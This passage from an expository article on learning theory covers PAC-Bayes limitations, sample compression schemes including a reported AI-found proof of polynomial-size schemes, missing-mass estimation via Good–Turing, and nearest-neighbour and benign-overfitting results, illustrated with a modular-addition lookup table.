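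The number of bits needed to encode a threshold depends on how many positions it can take. With 2^1000 possible positions, an evenly spread code needs 1,000 bits, so the Occam bound from 50 examples is vacuous. Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that a better prior or a well-chosen noisy posterior cannot fix this in general. For every sample size, every learning algorithm and every number N, there is a distribution with a true threshold on which, with probability at least 1/16, either the algorithm's risk exceeds 1/4 or the KL divergence of its posterior from the prior exceeds N. This holds for every prior, including one that depends on the distribution.

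The distribution has to depend on the algorithm. If the distribution is known in advance, the prior can be spread evenly over a grid of about 1/ε thresholds, one of which has a risk of at most ε. The KL divergence is then only about ln(1/ε). Livni and Moran therefore construct a bad distribution for each algorithm using Ramsey theory, which shows that any large enough structure contains regular patterns. In a large enough range of numbers, they find a large subset on which the algorithm's output depends almost only on the order of the examples and their labels, and hardly at all on the numbers themselves.

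On that subset, the probability that the posterior answers +1 for a new number depends on how many examples lie below it. If the algorithm has low risk, this probability must rise from near 0 to near 1, so it jumps at some example. When a different number replaces that example, the jump moves to the new number. The posterior therefore reveals the position of a training example, and no single prior can be close to the posteriors for most possible positions. The KL divergence grows without limit as the subset grows.

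The theorem shows that low risk does not imply a low KL divergence. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) makes the same point more generally: a learner will do well on new data if its hypothesis carries little information about the training data, but it can also do well when the hypothesis carries a lot. A high KL divergence doesn't show that a model is a lookup table either. A threshold function only compares its input with one stored number, and its KL divergence comes entirely from the digits of that number.

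The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) raises two objections: tighter bounds exist than the one in the paper, and classifying points on a line by a threshold has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too and that the result covers any class that contains these threshold classifiers. Their own caveat seems more serious. The sample size that a PAC-Bayes bound needs must grow with n, the size of the range of numbers, but the proof only shows growth like log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. For n = 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, log* n is 5. The theorem therefore leaves open whether useful PAC-Bayes bounds exist for thresholds on any range that a computer would use.

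### Bounds that get around the theorem

Livni and Moran's theorem covers priors that don't depend on the sample, so a learner can avoid it by splitting the data. The learner can pick a threshold from the first 25 examples, use it as both prior and posterior, and check it on the other 25, which amounts to a held-out test.

Grünwald and colleagues use all the training data instead. They pair each training example with one from a ghost sample, a second sample of the same size that the learner never sees. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on which member of each pair was in the training set. For a class with VC dimension d, they show that some learner that minimizes training error has a KL divergence from the prior of at most d ln(2n). Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so with 50 examples the divergence is at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, or under 7 bits. This holds whatever the range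 of numbers, because only the threshold's place among the 100 examples affects the divergence, and its remaining digits add nothing. The high-probability theorem divides the divergence by n and multiplies it by at least 32, so the bound is still vacuous at 50 examples, but the number of examples needed for a useful bound no longer depends on the range.

Conditioning on a ghost sample doesn't always give a useful bound. *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (2022) studies gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, on problems with convex losses. With Gaussian noise added to the final weights, both the ordinary and the conditional bound are vacuous with a probability that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The paper leaves open whether other priors would do better. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also give a counterexample in which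 most bounds of this kind fail but an argument from stability succeeds, where stability means that similar training sets lead to similar hypotheses.

With the most favourable prior, the average conditional KL divergence is the information that the learner's output gives about which member of each pair was in the training set, rather than a measure of the output's length. If inputs rarely repeat, a table of the training data reveals this for every pair, so the divergence is about one bit per example and the bound is vacuous. A learner that always returns the complete table of sums has a conditional KL divergence of zero, as does one that always returns `(a+b)%113`, because neither output depends on the training sample.

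## Learners that can be rebuilt from a few training examples

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds rely on a code or a prior fixed before the data are seen. Training examples can also describe a hypothesis. If a handful of them is enough to rebuild the hypothesis, the rest can be used to test it.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed this idea in 1986 under the name sample compression scheme. In such a scheme, a compressor receives a labelled sample, picks at most k of its examples, and may add at most b bits of side information. A reconstructor receives only these examples and bits, and must return a hypothesis that is right on every example in the original sample, including those it never received. The scheme must work for every sample that some hypothesis in a given class fits, with the same limits k and b however large the sample is. The size of the scheme is k + b.

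Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, illustrate the definition with rectangles. A point in the plane is positive if it lies inside an unknown rectangle whose sides are parallel to the axes. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, lowest and highest positive points in the sample, and the reconstructor returns the smallest such rectangle that contains them. Every positive point in the sample lies in this rectangle because the four kept points are the extreme ones. The unknown rectangle also contains the four points, so the smaller rectangle lies inside it and cannot include a negative point. Four examples and no side information are enough for a sample of any size.

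### The unused examples as a test set

Suppose we choose, before drawing the sample, which positions to keep, say the 3rd, 17th, 40th and 92nd, and what the side information will be. The reconstructed hypothesis then depends only on those four examples, and the other n − 4 are fresh draws. As with a perfect test score, a hypothesis with risk r fits all of them with probability at most e^(−r(n−4)).

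In reality the compressor chooses the positions after looking at the sample, so the guarantee needs a union bound over everything it could have chosen. Let N be the number of ways to choose the positions and the side information. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reconstructed hypothesis satisfies

risk ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k).

For rectangles and 1,000 examples, there are about 41.6 billion ways to choose at most four positions, so specifying one choice takes about 35 bits. With δ = 5%, the risk is at most 2.8%. For a hypothesis fixed beforehand that made no errors on 1,000 examples, the bound would be 0.30%, so choosing the hypothesis after seeing the examples makes the bound about nine times larger.

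The bound does not depend on how many digits the coordinates have. The kept examples supply the digits, so the corners can be arbitrary real numbers, even ones with no finite codeword. Specifying each kept example's position in the training set takes up to about log₂ n bits, and that example no longer counts as a test example.

This also gives a guarantee for the threshold functions that caused trouble for PAC-Bayes bounds. The compressor keeps the largest number labelled −1, and the reconstructor returns the threshold at that number. If no number is labelled −1, the compressor keeps nothing and the reconstructor answers +1 everywhere. With 50 examples the compressor has 51 possible choices, and the risk is at most 14%, however large the range of numbers.

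Some learners work this way without being designed to. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the perceptron as an example. A perceptron separates two kinds of inputs with a flat boundary. It changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong, by adding or subtracting that example, so the final weights are a sum of the examples that caused corrections. If every input has length 1 and some boundary through the origin separates the two kinds while staying at least a distance γ from every input, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² corrections. For γ = 0.1 that is at most 100, even if the perceptron has a million weights. With 10,000 training examples, the compression bound then limits its risk to 5.7%.

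Cai and colleagues also point out that the Occam bound is a special case of this one. A scheme that keeps no examples has to send the entire hypothesis as side information, so k = 0, N = 2^b, and the formula becomes the zero-error Occam bound for a b-bit description.

### What a table has to keep

Rebuilding a lookup table requires every example it stores. If no input occurs twice in the training data, the number of examples needed to rebuild the table, k, equals the number of training examples, n, so none are left to test it.

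A compressor might keep fewer examples by using its choice of which ones to keep to carry information, but this can't help if the labels are arbitrary. Bourneuf, Hodor and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Compression Schemes for Balls in Structurally Sparse Graphs*, note that different labellings of the same inputs must produce different messages, since otherwise the reconstructor could not tell them apart. With n different inputs and yes-or-no labels, there are 2^n labellings. If the compressor always keeps k examples, it can send N × 2^k different messages, because each kept example also shows its label. So N must be at least 2^(n−k). A hypothesis with a risk of one half fits the n − k unused examples with probability 2^(−(n−k)), and multiplying this by N gives at least 1. The union bound can therefore never rule out a risk of one half, which is what a coin toss achieves.

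The same kind of counting relates the size of a compression scheme to the VC dimension. *Compression and VC-Dimension* shows that a scheme of size k cannot exist for a class whose VC dimension is 8k or more. Sally Floyd and Warmuth proved the sharper result that a scheme without side information needs at least d/5 examples for a class of VC dimension d.

In the running example, the three kinds of hypothesis compare as follows, with the Occam bounds from before in the last column.

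| Hypothesis that fits all 3,830 examples | Examples kept | Side information | Compression bound | Occam bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule | 0 | 200 bits | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid of addition and a 225-row table | at most 225 | 100 bits | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Training table | about 3,309 | none | 2.9 | 4.09 |

The hybrid keeps one training example for each sum that occurs, and its side information describes the addition. The training table keeps one copy of each different pair, which leaves the 521 repeated draws as a test. The table passes, but specifying which positions it kept takes about 2,200 bits, far too many for 521 test examples to support a strong bound. The exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 95% on the table's risk, compared with a risk of 99.1% for a blind guess. A learner that stores all its data can still predict well, as nearest-neighbour rules sometimes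 do, but sample compression can't explain that success.

The complete table of sums again avoids the penalty, this time if someone builds it into the reconstructor before the data arrive. The compressor then sends nothing, and the bound on the risk is 0.08%. A compression scheme measures only how much a hypothesis takes from the sample, so the hypothesis itself need not have a short description, as Goldberg and colleagues note.

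### From learnability back to compression

A small scheme guarantees learning. Littlestone and Warmuth also asked the converse, whether every learnable class has a scheme of bounded size. If so, success on new data would imply some form of compactness. For yes-or-no labels, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, so the question is whether some function of d bounds the scheme's size.

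In 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that keeping a number of examples proportional to d is always enough. Warmuth later offered $600 for a solution. For several structured families of classes, researchers found schemes that keep exactly d examples. Early schemes for general classes kept a number proportional to d log n, which grows with the sample size n.

Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved in 2016 that a bound independent of n exists. They first weight the hypotheses in a class so that, at every sample point, most of the weight is on the right answer. They then use these weights to draw a short list of hypotheses whose majority vote is still right at every sample point. The length of the list depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of hypotheses that the inputs can split in every possible way. This number is finite whenever d is, but it can be almost as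 large as 2^(d+1), so the size of the scheme can be exponential in d.

Several attempts to close the gap between d and 2^d have failed. Floyd and Warmuth suggested placing an arbitrary class inside a larger one of a well-behaved kind, for which small schemes exist. In 2024 Zachary Chase and colleagues ruled out that approach by proving that for some classes the larger class must have a VC dimension exponential in d. Chase (2022) had earlier announced a proof that d examples always suffice, in *Optimally compressing VC classes*, but replaced it with an empty file the next day.

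### A vote of representatives

In November 2026, Cai and colleagues announced a scheme whose size is polynomial in d, with O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits of side information. Like Moran and Yehudayoff's scheme, it ends in a weighted vote of hypotheses from the class, but it gives the reconstructor a more compact encoding of which hypotheses vote.

Before any data arrive, the compressor and the reconstructor agree on an order of the hypotheses in the class. The compressor picks some sample points and sends them without using their labels. Hypotheses that label all these points alike form a group. For thresholds on a number line, three points cut the line into four stretches, and the thresholds within each stretch form a group. The first hypothesis of each group in the agreed order becomes its representative, and only representatives vote. The reconstructor can work out the representatives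 from the points alone. A class of VC dimension d has at most (w + 1)^d groups for w points, instead of the 2^w that arbitrary labellings would allow.

The representatives then need weights. Suppose that some weighting puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong answer at every sample point. The compressor starts from equal weights. In each round, it finds the sample point where the current weights do worst, records the point with its label, and lowers the weight of each representative that gets it wrong. After about d log d rounds, the average of the weights over all rounds gives a majority to the right answer at every sample point. The reconstructor can repeat the updates from the recorded points and reach the same vote without knowing the suitable weighting.

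Choosing the unlabelled points is the difficult part, because the first hypothesis in a group, its representative, may be badly wrong elsewhere in the sample. The compressor starts with no points and puts all the weight on one hypothesis that fits the sample. In each round it moves as much weight as it can toward the earlier hypotheses within each group, while staying within a small error allowance at each sample point. It then adds points that split the groups. If the representatives now hold at least a quarter of the weight, the search ends. Otherwise, the weight has spread over more groups. Cai and colleagues measure this spread by its entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the group of a hypothesis drawn according to the weights. They prove that every round without success raises the entropy by more than 1/128 bit. The entropy can't exceed d log₂(w + 1), which grows very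 slowly with the number of points w, so the search must end after about d log d rounds. Each round adds about d log d points, which gives the theorem's total of d² log² d.

The constants in the proof are huge. For d = 1 they allow for more than two billion unlabelled points, although a threshold function needs only one example. The theorem matters for how the size grows with d, but its constants are too large to give a useful bound on the risk of a real learner.

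Cai and colleagues state that the proof was found autonomously by Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model. It was prompted to resolve the conjecture or, failing that, to prove a weaker bound, with no hints about the approach. It first found a scheme of size about d^16, then lowered the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2, at a total cost of about $344. The human authors simplified the proof, connected it to earlier work and took responsibility for its correctness. They include Moran and Warmuth, who know the problem very well, so the proof deserves more trust than an unreviewed machine proof. But nobody outside the group seems to have published a check yet, and Chase's withdrawn proof is a good reason to wait for one.

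Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough, which remains unproven even if the new proof is correct. According to Cai and colleagues, no class with yes-or-no labels is known to need more than d labelled examples. But Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Gábor Tardos found a class of VC dimension 2 that needs three examples when the message cannot include their labels.

### The scheme belongs to the class

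Even a scheme of the conjectured size would reveal little about the inside of a successful learner. The theorem guarantees that a scheme exists for the class, but the learner someone actually ran may still depend on more than a few examples. It might return a different hypothesis that also fits the sample but can be rebuilt only from the whole sample. The perceptron is more informative because its scheme comes from the learner's own updates.

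The reconstructed hypothesis may also be very different from every member of the class. Bourneuf and colleagues call a scheme proper if the reconstructor always returns a member, as the rectangle scheme does. They build proper schemes for sets of points within some distance of a centre in tree-like networks, where the general theorem only gives schemes that return a vote among hypotheses. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, a vote can involve up to (k + 1)^d hypotheses, which is about 10^20 with 100 kept examples and d = 10. Such a vote has a short description in terms of the sample, but it is hard to see it as a compact model of the task.

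Finding the message may also take a great deal of computation. Cai and colleagues bound only its size, and both procedures refer to an ordered list of the entire class. For a network, the class contains every function that some setting of the weights computes. If the architecture can fit arbitrary labels on all n of its training inputs, its VC dimension d is at least n, and a scheme of size d² log² d would be larger than the sample.

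### More than two labels

Compression schemes also work with any finite number of labels, such as the 113 possible answers in the running example. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024) converts schemes for yes-or-no labels into schemes for multiclass problems and numerical predictions. Cai and colleagues combine these conversions with their theorem to get a scheme whose size is roughly quadratic in a multiclass counterpart of the VC dimension.

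With infinitely many labels, a learnable class need not have a compression scheme of bounded size. Chirag Pabbaraju found a learnable class, with the whole numbers as labels, for which the size of any scheme must grow almost in proportion to log n, where n is the number of training examples. But Nataly Brukhim and colleagues had already shown that every learnable multiclass problem has a scheme whose size grows no faster than a power of log n. The fraction of the sample that such a scheme keeps shrinks to zero as n grows, and so does its bound on the risk.

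### When learning requires an Occam algorithm

An older converse measures compression in bits instead of examples. It uses the Occam algorithms from the theorem of Blumer and colleagues, which efficiently find a hypothesis that fits the sample and whose length grows more slowly than the sample. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved in 1990 that for many classes, an efficient learner can exist only if an Occam algorithm does. Their result requires that correcting a hypothesis on a short list of inputs gives another hypothesis in the class that isn't much longer.

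The argument turns any learner into a compressor. Suppose a learner reaches risk ε on a target rule of s bits in at most (s/ε)^c steps. It writes at most one bit per step, so its hypothesis has at most (s/ε)^c bits. Now let the learner draw its examples at random from the n training examples, so that its risk is the fraction of them it gets wrong, and set its target risk to ε = n^(−1/(c+1)). With high probability, its hypothesis gets at most εn = n^(c/(c+1)) training examples wrong, and a list of exceptions corrects those. The hypothesis and the list both grow like n^(c/(c+1)), more slowly than n. For the 3,830 sums and c = 1, the target risk would be 1.6%, which leaves at most 61 exceptions, or about 1,250 bits at 20.5 bits each.

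The compressed hypothesis in this proof can thus be a rule with a small lookup table attached. The proof also assumes a learner that succeeds under every distribution, because the proof replaces the original distribution with one that is uniform over the training examples. Success on held-out data from a single distribution does not meet that condition.

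## How often a table meets an input it has not stored

For a table of the training data, we can calculate the risk itself instead of only bounding it. If every input has one correct answer, the table is right on every input it has stored and can err only on inputs that never occurred in the training sample. The total probability of those inputs is called the missing mass, so

risk of the table = missing mass × error rate of its guesses on unseen inputs.

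In the running example, a given pair is missed by a single draw with probability 1 − 1/12,769 and by all 3,830 draws with probability (1 − 1/12,769)^3,830 ≈ 0.741. This is also the expected missing mass, because all pairs are equally likely. The table guesses blindly on pairs it has not stored, and these guesses are wrong 99.1% of the time, so it errs on about 73.4% of fresh pairs. The compression bound guaranteed only that its risk was at most 95%.

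### Estimating the missing mass from the sample

That calculation used the probability of every pair, which nobody knows for most real data, but we can estimate the missing mass from the training sample itself. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) describes how Alan Turing found this way of estimating it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that someone picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. People tended to open the book at the same places, for instance where the binding was creased, so some entries came up repeatedly. Turing wanted to know how likely the current entry was to have come up before. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

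The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of inputs that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by n. If one draw is removed, the other n − 1 draws form a sample of their own, and the removed draw is a fresh draw from the same distribution. The chance that it is absent from the others is therefore their missing mass, and checking whether it is absent gives a crude estimate of that chance, either 1 or 0. Averaging these estimates over all n draws gives the Good–Turing estimate, because a draw is absent from the others exactly when its input occurs once.

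On average, then, the estimate equals the missing mass of a sample with one fewer draw. That is slightly more than the missing mass of the full sample, and McAllester and Schapire prove that the excess is at most 1/n. In the running example, about 2,838 pairs occur exactly once, so the estimate is 2,838/3,830, which is again 0.741, and the excess is about 0.00006.

An estimate that is right on average could still be far off for a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

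missing mass ≤ Good–Turing estimate + 4.56 √(ln(3/δ)/n).

For 3,830 examples and δ = 5%, the allowance is 15 percentage points, which is large. Better bounds were hard to prove because the missing mass is a sum with one term for each possible input, equal to the input's probability if it is absent and zero otherwise. These terms can differ enormously in size, and McAllester and Ortiz (2003) explain in *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* that Hoeffding's inequality and similar standard inequalities are inadequate for such sums. The terms are also not independent. A draw that misses one input must hit another, so the absence of one input makes the absence of others less likely. This dependence makes the sum vary less, so a bound proved for independent terms still applies.

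*On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2012) gives a short proof that the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−nε²), and falls short by more than ε with probability at most about e^(−1.92nε²). In the running example, it therefore exceeds 0.741 by more than 2.8 points in at most 5% of samples, and falls short by more than 2.0 points in at most another 5%. The estimate also varies from sample to sample. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error in the worst case is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For 3,830 examples, the typical error is therefore at most about 1.3 points.

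### Few inputs and heavy tails

An input with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass. This is small for common inputs, which the sample almost surely contains, and for very rare ones, which hardly ever come up. It is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), where it is below 1/(en), with e ≈ 2.718. If there are m possible inputs, the expected missing mass is therefore below m/(en). For samples no larger than m, Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give an upper bound of e^(−n/m) and show that equally likely inputs are the worst case. So at this sample size, modular addition with uniform pairs is about as hard for a table as any task with 12,769 possible inputs can be.

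A table does much better when it has few possible inputs. Suppose the hybrid of addition and a 225-row table fills its rows from 3,830 training examples. The expected missing mass is then below 2.2% for any distribution over the sums, and only 0.17% for uniform pairs. With uniform pairs, about 219 of the 225 sums occur in the sample, and the missing ones are nearly always close to 0 or 224, which few pairs produce. At a missing mass of 0.17%, the hybrid has an 18% chance of passing a thousand-question test without an error.

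In many real collections, a few inputs are very common and many are rare. Under Zipf's law, for example, the frequency of the j-th most common word in a language is roughly proportional to 1/j. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) uses a theorem by Samuel Karlin about such distributions. If the probability of the j-th most common input falls like 1/j^(1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the number of inputs seen exactly once in n draws grows like n^α. Dividing by n gives the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next input is new, so the missing mass shrinks like n^(α−1).

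For a slightly steeper law than Zipf's, with probabilities proportional to 1/j^1.25 over an infinite list of inputs, α is 0.8 and the missing mass is about 1.08/n^0.2. The table compares this missing mass with that of the uniform pairs.

| Training examples | Missing mass, 12,769 equally likely pairs | Missing mass, 1/j^1.25 law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,830 | 74% | 21% |
| 38,300 | 5% | 13% |
| 383,000 | below 10^(−12) | 8% |
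| 3,830,000 | practically zero | 5% |

At first a table does much better on the heavy-tailed task, because it soon stores the common inputs. After that, halving the missing mass takes 32 times as many examples. Other distributions are worse still. Berend and Kontorovich prove that for any sequence of numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, some distribution over an infinite list of inputs keeps the expected missing mass above that sequence. This is why the textbook learner Memorize has no guaranteed learning speed.

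The Good–Turing estimate is most informative for heavy-tailed distributions, where many inputs occur exactly once. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that its ratio to the true missing mass tends to 1 for such distributions, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that it converges about as fast as any estimator can. For the hybrid, only six or seven sums occur exactly once, give or take two, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a third, but a third of 0.17% hardly matters. Proofs that a learner may have to memorize to predict well also rely on inputs seen exactly once.

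### Test questions that a table has already seen

A table and a rule both answer correctly when a test input also occurs in the training set, so held-out accuracy is evidence against a table only on test inputs absent from that set. In the running example, the table has stored about 259 of 1,000 fresh pairs. It gets those right, guesses about 7 of the other 741 correctly, and scores 26.6%.

If 90% of the test questions also occur in the training data, a lookup table scores at least 90%. A model that scores 95% on this test might answer only half of the new questions correctly, since the stored ones could account for the rest of its score. If a model answers all 1,000 questions on a test correctly but 900 are copies, only 100 test it on inputs it has not seen. Its error rate on such inputs could be as high as 3.0% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.30% if all 1,000 questions were new. The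 0.30% limit still applies to the model's overall error rate if copies are as common in use as in the test.

Nanda and colleagues avoided exact copies by testing only on pairs outside the training set. But their pairs are ordered, so 17 + 58 and 58 + 17 are different inputs with the same answer. With a random 30% of the pairs in the training set, about 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image there. A table that also looks up the mirror image would get those right without doing any addition. It would still fail on most held-out pairs, so a near-perfect score rules out such a table, but a score of 30% would not. A check for exact duplicates would have missed this overlap, so one also has to count near-duplicates, and what counts as "near" depends on the task.

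### Images and long texts

The chance that a table with n rows contains a new input is at most n times the probability of the most likely input. If no single image has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up, a table of a million images contains a new image at most 0.1% of the time. The missing mass, which is the probability that a new input is not in the table, is then at least 99.9%. Long texts are similarly hard to cover. With only ten equally plausible choices for each of a hundred words, there are 10^100 possible texts. Berend and Kontorovich note that for inputs that vary continuously, the missing mass is exactly 1 for any sample size.

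If the collection contains no copies, a table that needs exact matches does no better than guessing on held-out data. Any real success on that data therefore rules out such a table. But this is a weak conclusion, because it doesn't rule out a more useful table that looks for a stored input similar to the new one.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) extends the missing mass to this case. For a chosen distance measure and radius r, the missing mass becomes the probability that a new input lies farther than r from every input in the sample. One of Maurer's examples is the chance that lightning strikes more than a given distance from all earlier strikes. The leave-one-out estimate is now the fraction of sample points that lie farther than r from all the others, and on average it still exceeds the missing mass by at most 1/n. Maurer's general limit on its typical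 error is √(7/n), or 4.3 percentage points for 3,830 examples.

How much this lowers the missing mass depends on the number of dimensions. Berend and Kontorovich replace the number of possible inputs m in their bound with the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the whole space. Suppose an input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and two inputs are close if they differ by at most 0.1 in every position. Covering the space then takes 5^d balls. The bound drops to 5% after 184 examples when d = 2, but only after about 72 million when d = 10.

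In very high dimensions, grouping may not help. Maurer considers points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Almost all pairs of points are about 1.41 apart, so with a grouping radius of 1.2, nearly every new point is far from the whole sample. If the distribution also occasionally produces the centre of the sphere, which is within 1.2 of every point, the missing mass falls to zero as soon as the centre appears in the sample. No method can reliably estimate the expected missing mass for all such distributions, although the Good–Turing estimate still tracks the missing mass of the sample at hand. Maurer expects real data to behave better, because the processes that produce them often have far fewer degrees of freedom than the data have coordinates.

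Grouping also changes the formula for the table's risk, because the answer stored for a similar input may be wrong for the new one. Suppose a table for modular addition falls back on a stored pair in which one of the two numbers differs by 1, counting 112 and 0 as neighbours. The missing mass falls from 74% to 22%, but every fallback gives an answer that is off by one, so the risk rises slightly, from 73.4% to 73.9%. If the table instead treats two pairs as similar when they have the same ordinary sum, the missing mass is 0.17% and every match gives the right answer. This table is the hybrid again, and it has to add the two numbers to decide which pairs are similar.

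A histogram rule, the standard version of such a table, sorts inputs into fixed cells and answers with the most common training label in the input's cell. McAllester and Ortiz bound both its error and the missing mass. The rule needs few enough cells for the sample to fill, and inputs in the same cell must share an answer. Finding such cells can be most of what learning the task requires.

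## Learners that store all their data and still predict well

A nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example and gives a new input the label of the closest stored input, by some chosen measure of distance. It never summarizes the examples, so its store grows with each one, yet it can predict almost as well as any other method.

### One neighbour

In many tasks the input doesn't determine the label. Suppose the label is 0 or 1, and an input x has label 1 with probability η(x). The best prediction at x is the more likely label, which is wrong with probability e(x), the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). The average of e(x) over all inputs is the Bayes risk R*, the lowest risk any predictor can have.

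Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, proved that as the sample grows without limit, the risk of the nearest-neighbour rule is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the lowest possible risk. This bound is no more than twice R*. With enough data, the nearest stored input lies almost exactly at x, so its label, like the new one, is 1 with probability about η(x). The two labels are independent, so they differ with probability about 2η(1 − η), which equals 2e(1 − e), where e is the smaller of η and 1 − η. The average of e over inputs is R*, so the average of 2e(1 − e) is 2R* minus twice the average of e². The average of e² is at least R*², so the risk is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

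If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the best predictor is wrong 10% of the time and the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 18% of the time. Without noise, both error rates reach zero. Cover wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1982) that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample.

Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that this density and η are continuous almost everywhere. According to Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981), later work by Charles Stone implies their result for every distribution. But the result describes only the limit of infinite data. According to lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2020), the nearest neighbour may be very far away, especially in high dimensions. Tables of similar inputs have the same problem.

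### Fitting the noise where it does no harm

The rule errs 18% of the time instead of 10% because it copies flipped labels. A vote among k neighbours, with k growing along with the sample, removes the extra error but no longer reproduces every training label. An interpolating learner fits every training label, including the noisy ones, and textbooks long treated such a fit as a sign that the learner would predict badly. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov proved in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) that a learner can fit every noisy label and still approach the truth as fast as any method can.

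Their learner predicts a number by taking a weighted average of the stored labels. A stored input at distance r from the new one gets weight (r/h)^(−a) if r is at most h, and zero weight otherwise. The weight becomes infinite as r goes to zero, so the learner returns exactly the stored label at a training input. Donald Shepard used weights of this kind in 1968 to draw smooth surfaces through scattered points.

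A small example shows how little the noise matters away from the stored inputs. With 1,000 inputs on the line from 0 to 1, h = 0.1 and a = 0.49, about 200 stored inputs lie within reach of a typical new one, and their total weight is about 390. If one of them has a badly wrong label, it gets 2.4% of the weight at a distance of 0.001, the typical gap between inputs. Its share rises to 42% at a distance of one millionth and reaches 100% only at the input itself. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, describes the result as a smooth estimate with small spikes at the data points, and a new input almost never lands on one of these spikes.

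The theorem needs a to be less than d/2, where d is the number of dimensions, and h to shrink like n^(−1/(2β+d)). Here β measures the smoothness of the true function, with β = 1 for one of limited slope. The average squared distance from the truth is then at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)). It has two sources:

- Stored inputs within reach have slightly different true values, which adds at most about h^(2β).
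- The noise in their labels does not average out completely, which adds about 1/(nh^d), since about nh^d stored inputs are within reach.

The condition a < d/2 keeps the average squared weight finite, so no single neighbour dominates too often. The chosen h balances the two sources of error. In the example, h = 0.1 is the value the theorem gives for β = 1, and a thousand times as much data would reduce the error bound by a factor of 100.

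### Hiding noise in unimportant directions

Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each coordinate of the input by a coefficient and adding the results. With more coordinates than examples, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) studies the set with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares, and determines when it predicts almost as well as the true coefficients even though it fits all the noise. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

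The answer depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances in order (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), and define two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

r_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k) / λ_(k+1),

R_k = (sum of λ_i for i > k)² / (sum of λ_i² for i > k).

If p directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks equal p. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The noise then adds to the risk an amount proportional to

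noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The learner has to estimate the first k* directions, as in ordinary regression, and the others absorb the noise. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_k* and r₀/n all go to zero. The last condition keeps the many weak directions from obscuring the signal.

Suppose there are 100 examples, and the label is the first coordinate plus noise, both with variance 1. There are also p irrelevant coordinates with variance 1/p each. For p = 10,000, the formula gives 1/100 + 100/10,000 = 2%. A direct calculation for Gaussian data agrees:

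| Irrelevant coordinates | Risk above the best possible, as a share of the noise variance |
| --- | --- |
| 200 | 102% |
| 1,000 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 1.1% |

More irrelevant coordinates help because the fit spreads the noise over more of them, so the noise has little effect on predictions for new inputs. But the total variance of these coordinates must stay small. If 10,000 of them had variance 0.1 each, the fitted coefficient of the first coordinate would shrink to about 0.09, and the predictor would miss 83% of the signal's variance.

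In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed spectrum, overfitting is benign only if the spectrum falls within a very narrow range. For example, if λ_k falls like k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), overfitting is benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Bartlett and colleagues therefore consider benign overfitting more typical when the number of dimensions is finite but much larger than the sample size.

### What these learners cost in bits

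If a hypothesis reproduces every noisy label, its description must also encode the noise. When 10% of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random and no input repeats, encoding the flips takes about 0.469 bits per example under any code fixed in advance. Even if the description encoded nothing else, the Occam bound for hypotheses with zero training error would only limit the error rate on new data to about 28%, however large the sample. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rate on new data of this kind approaches 18% as the sample grows.

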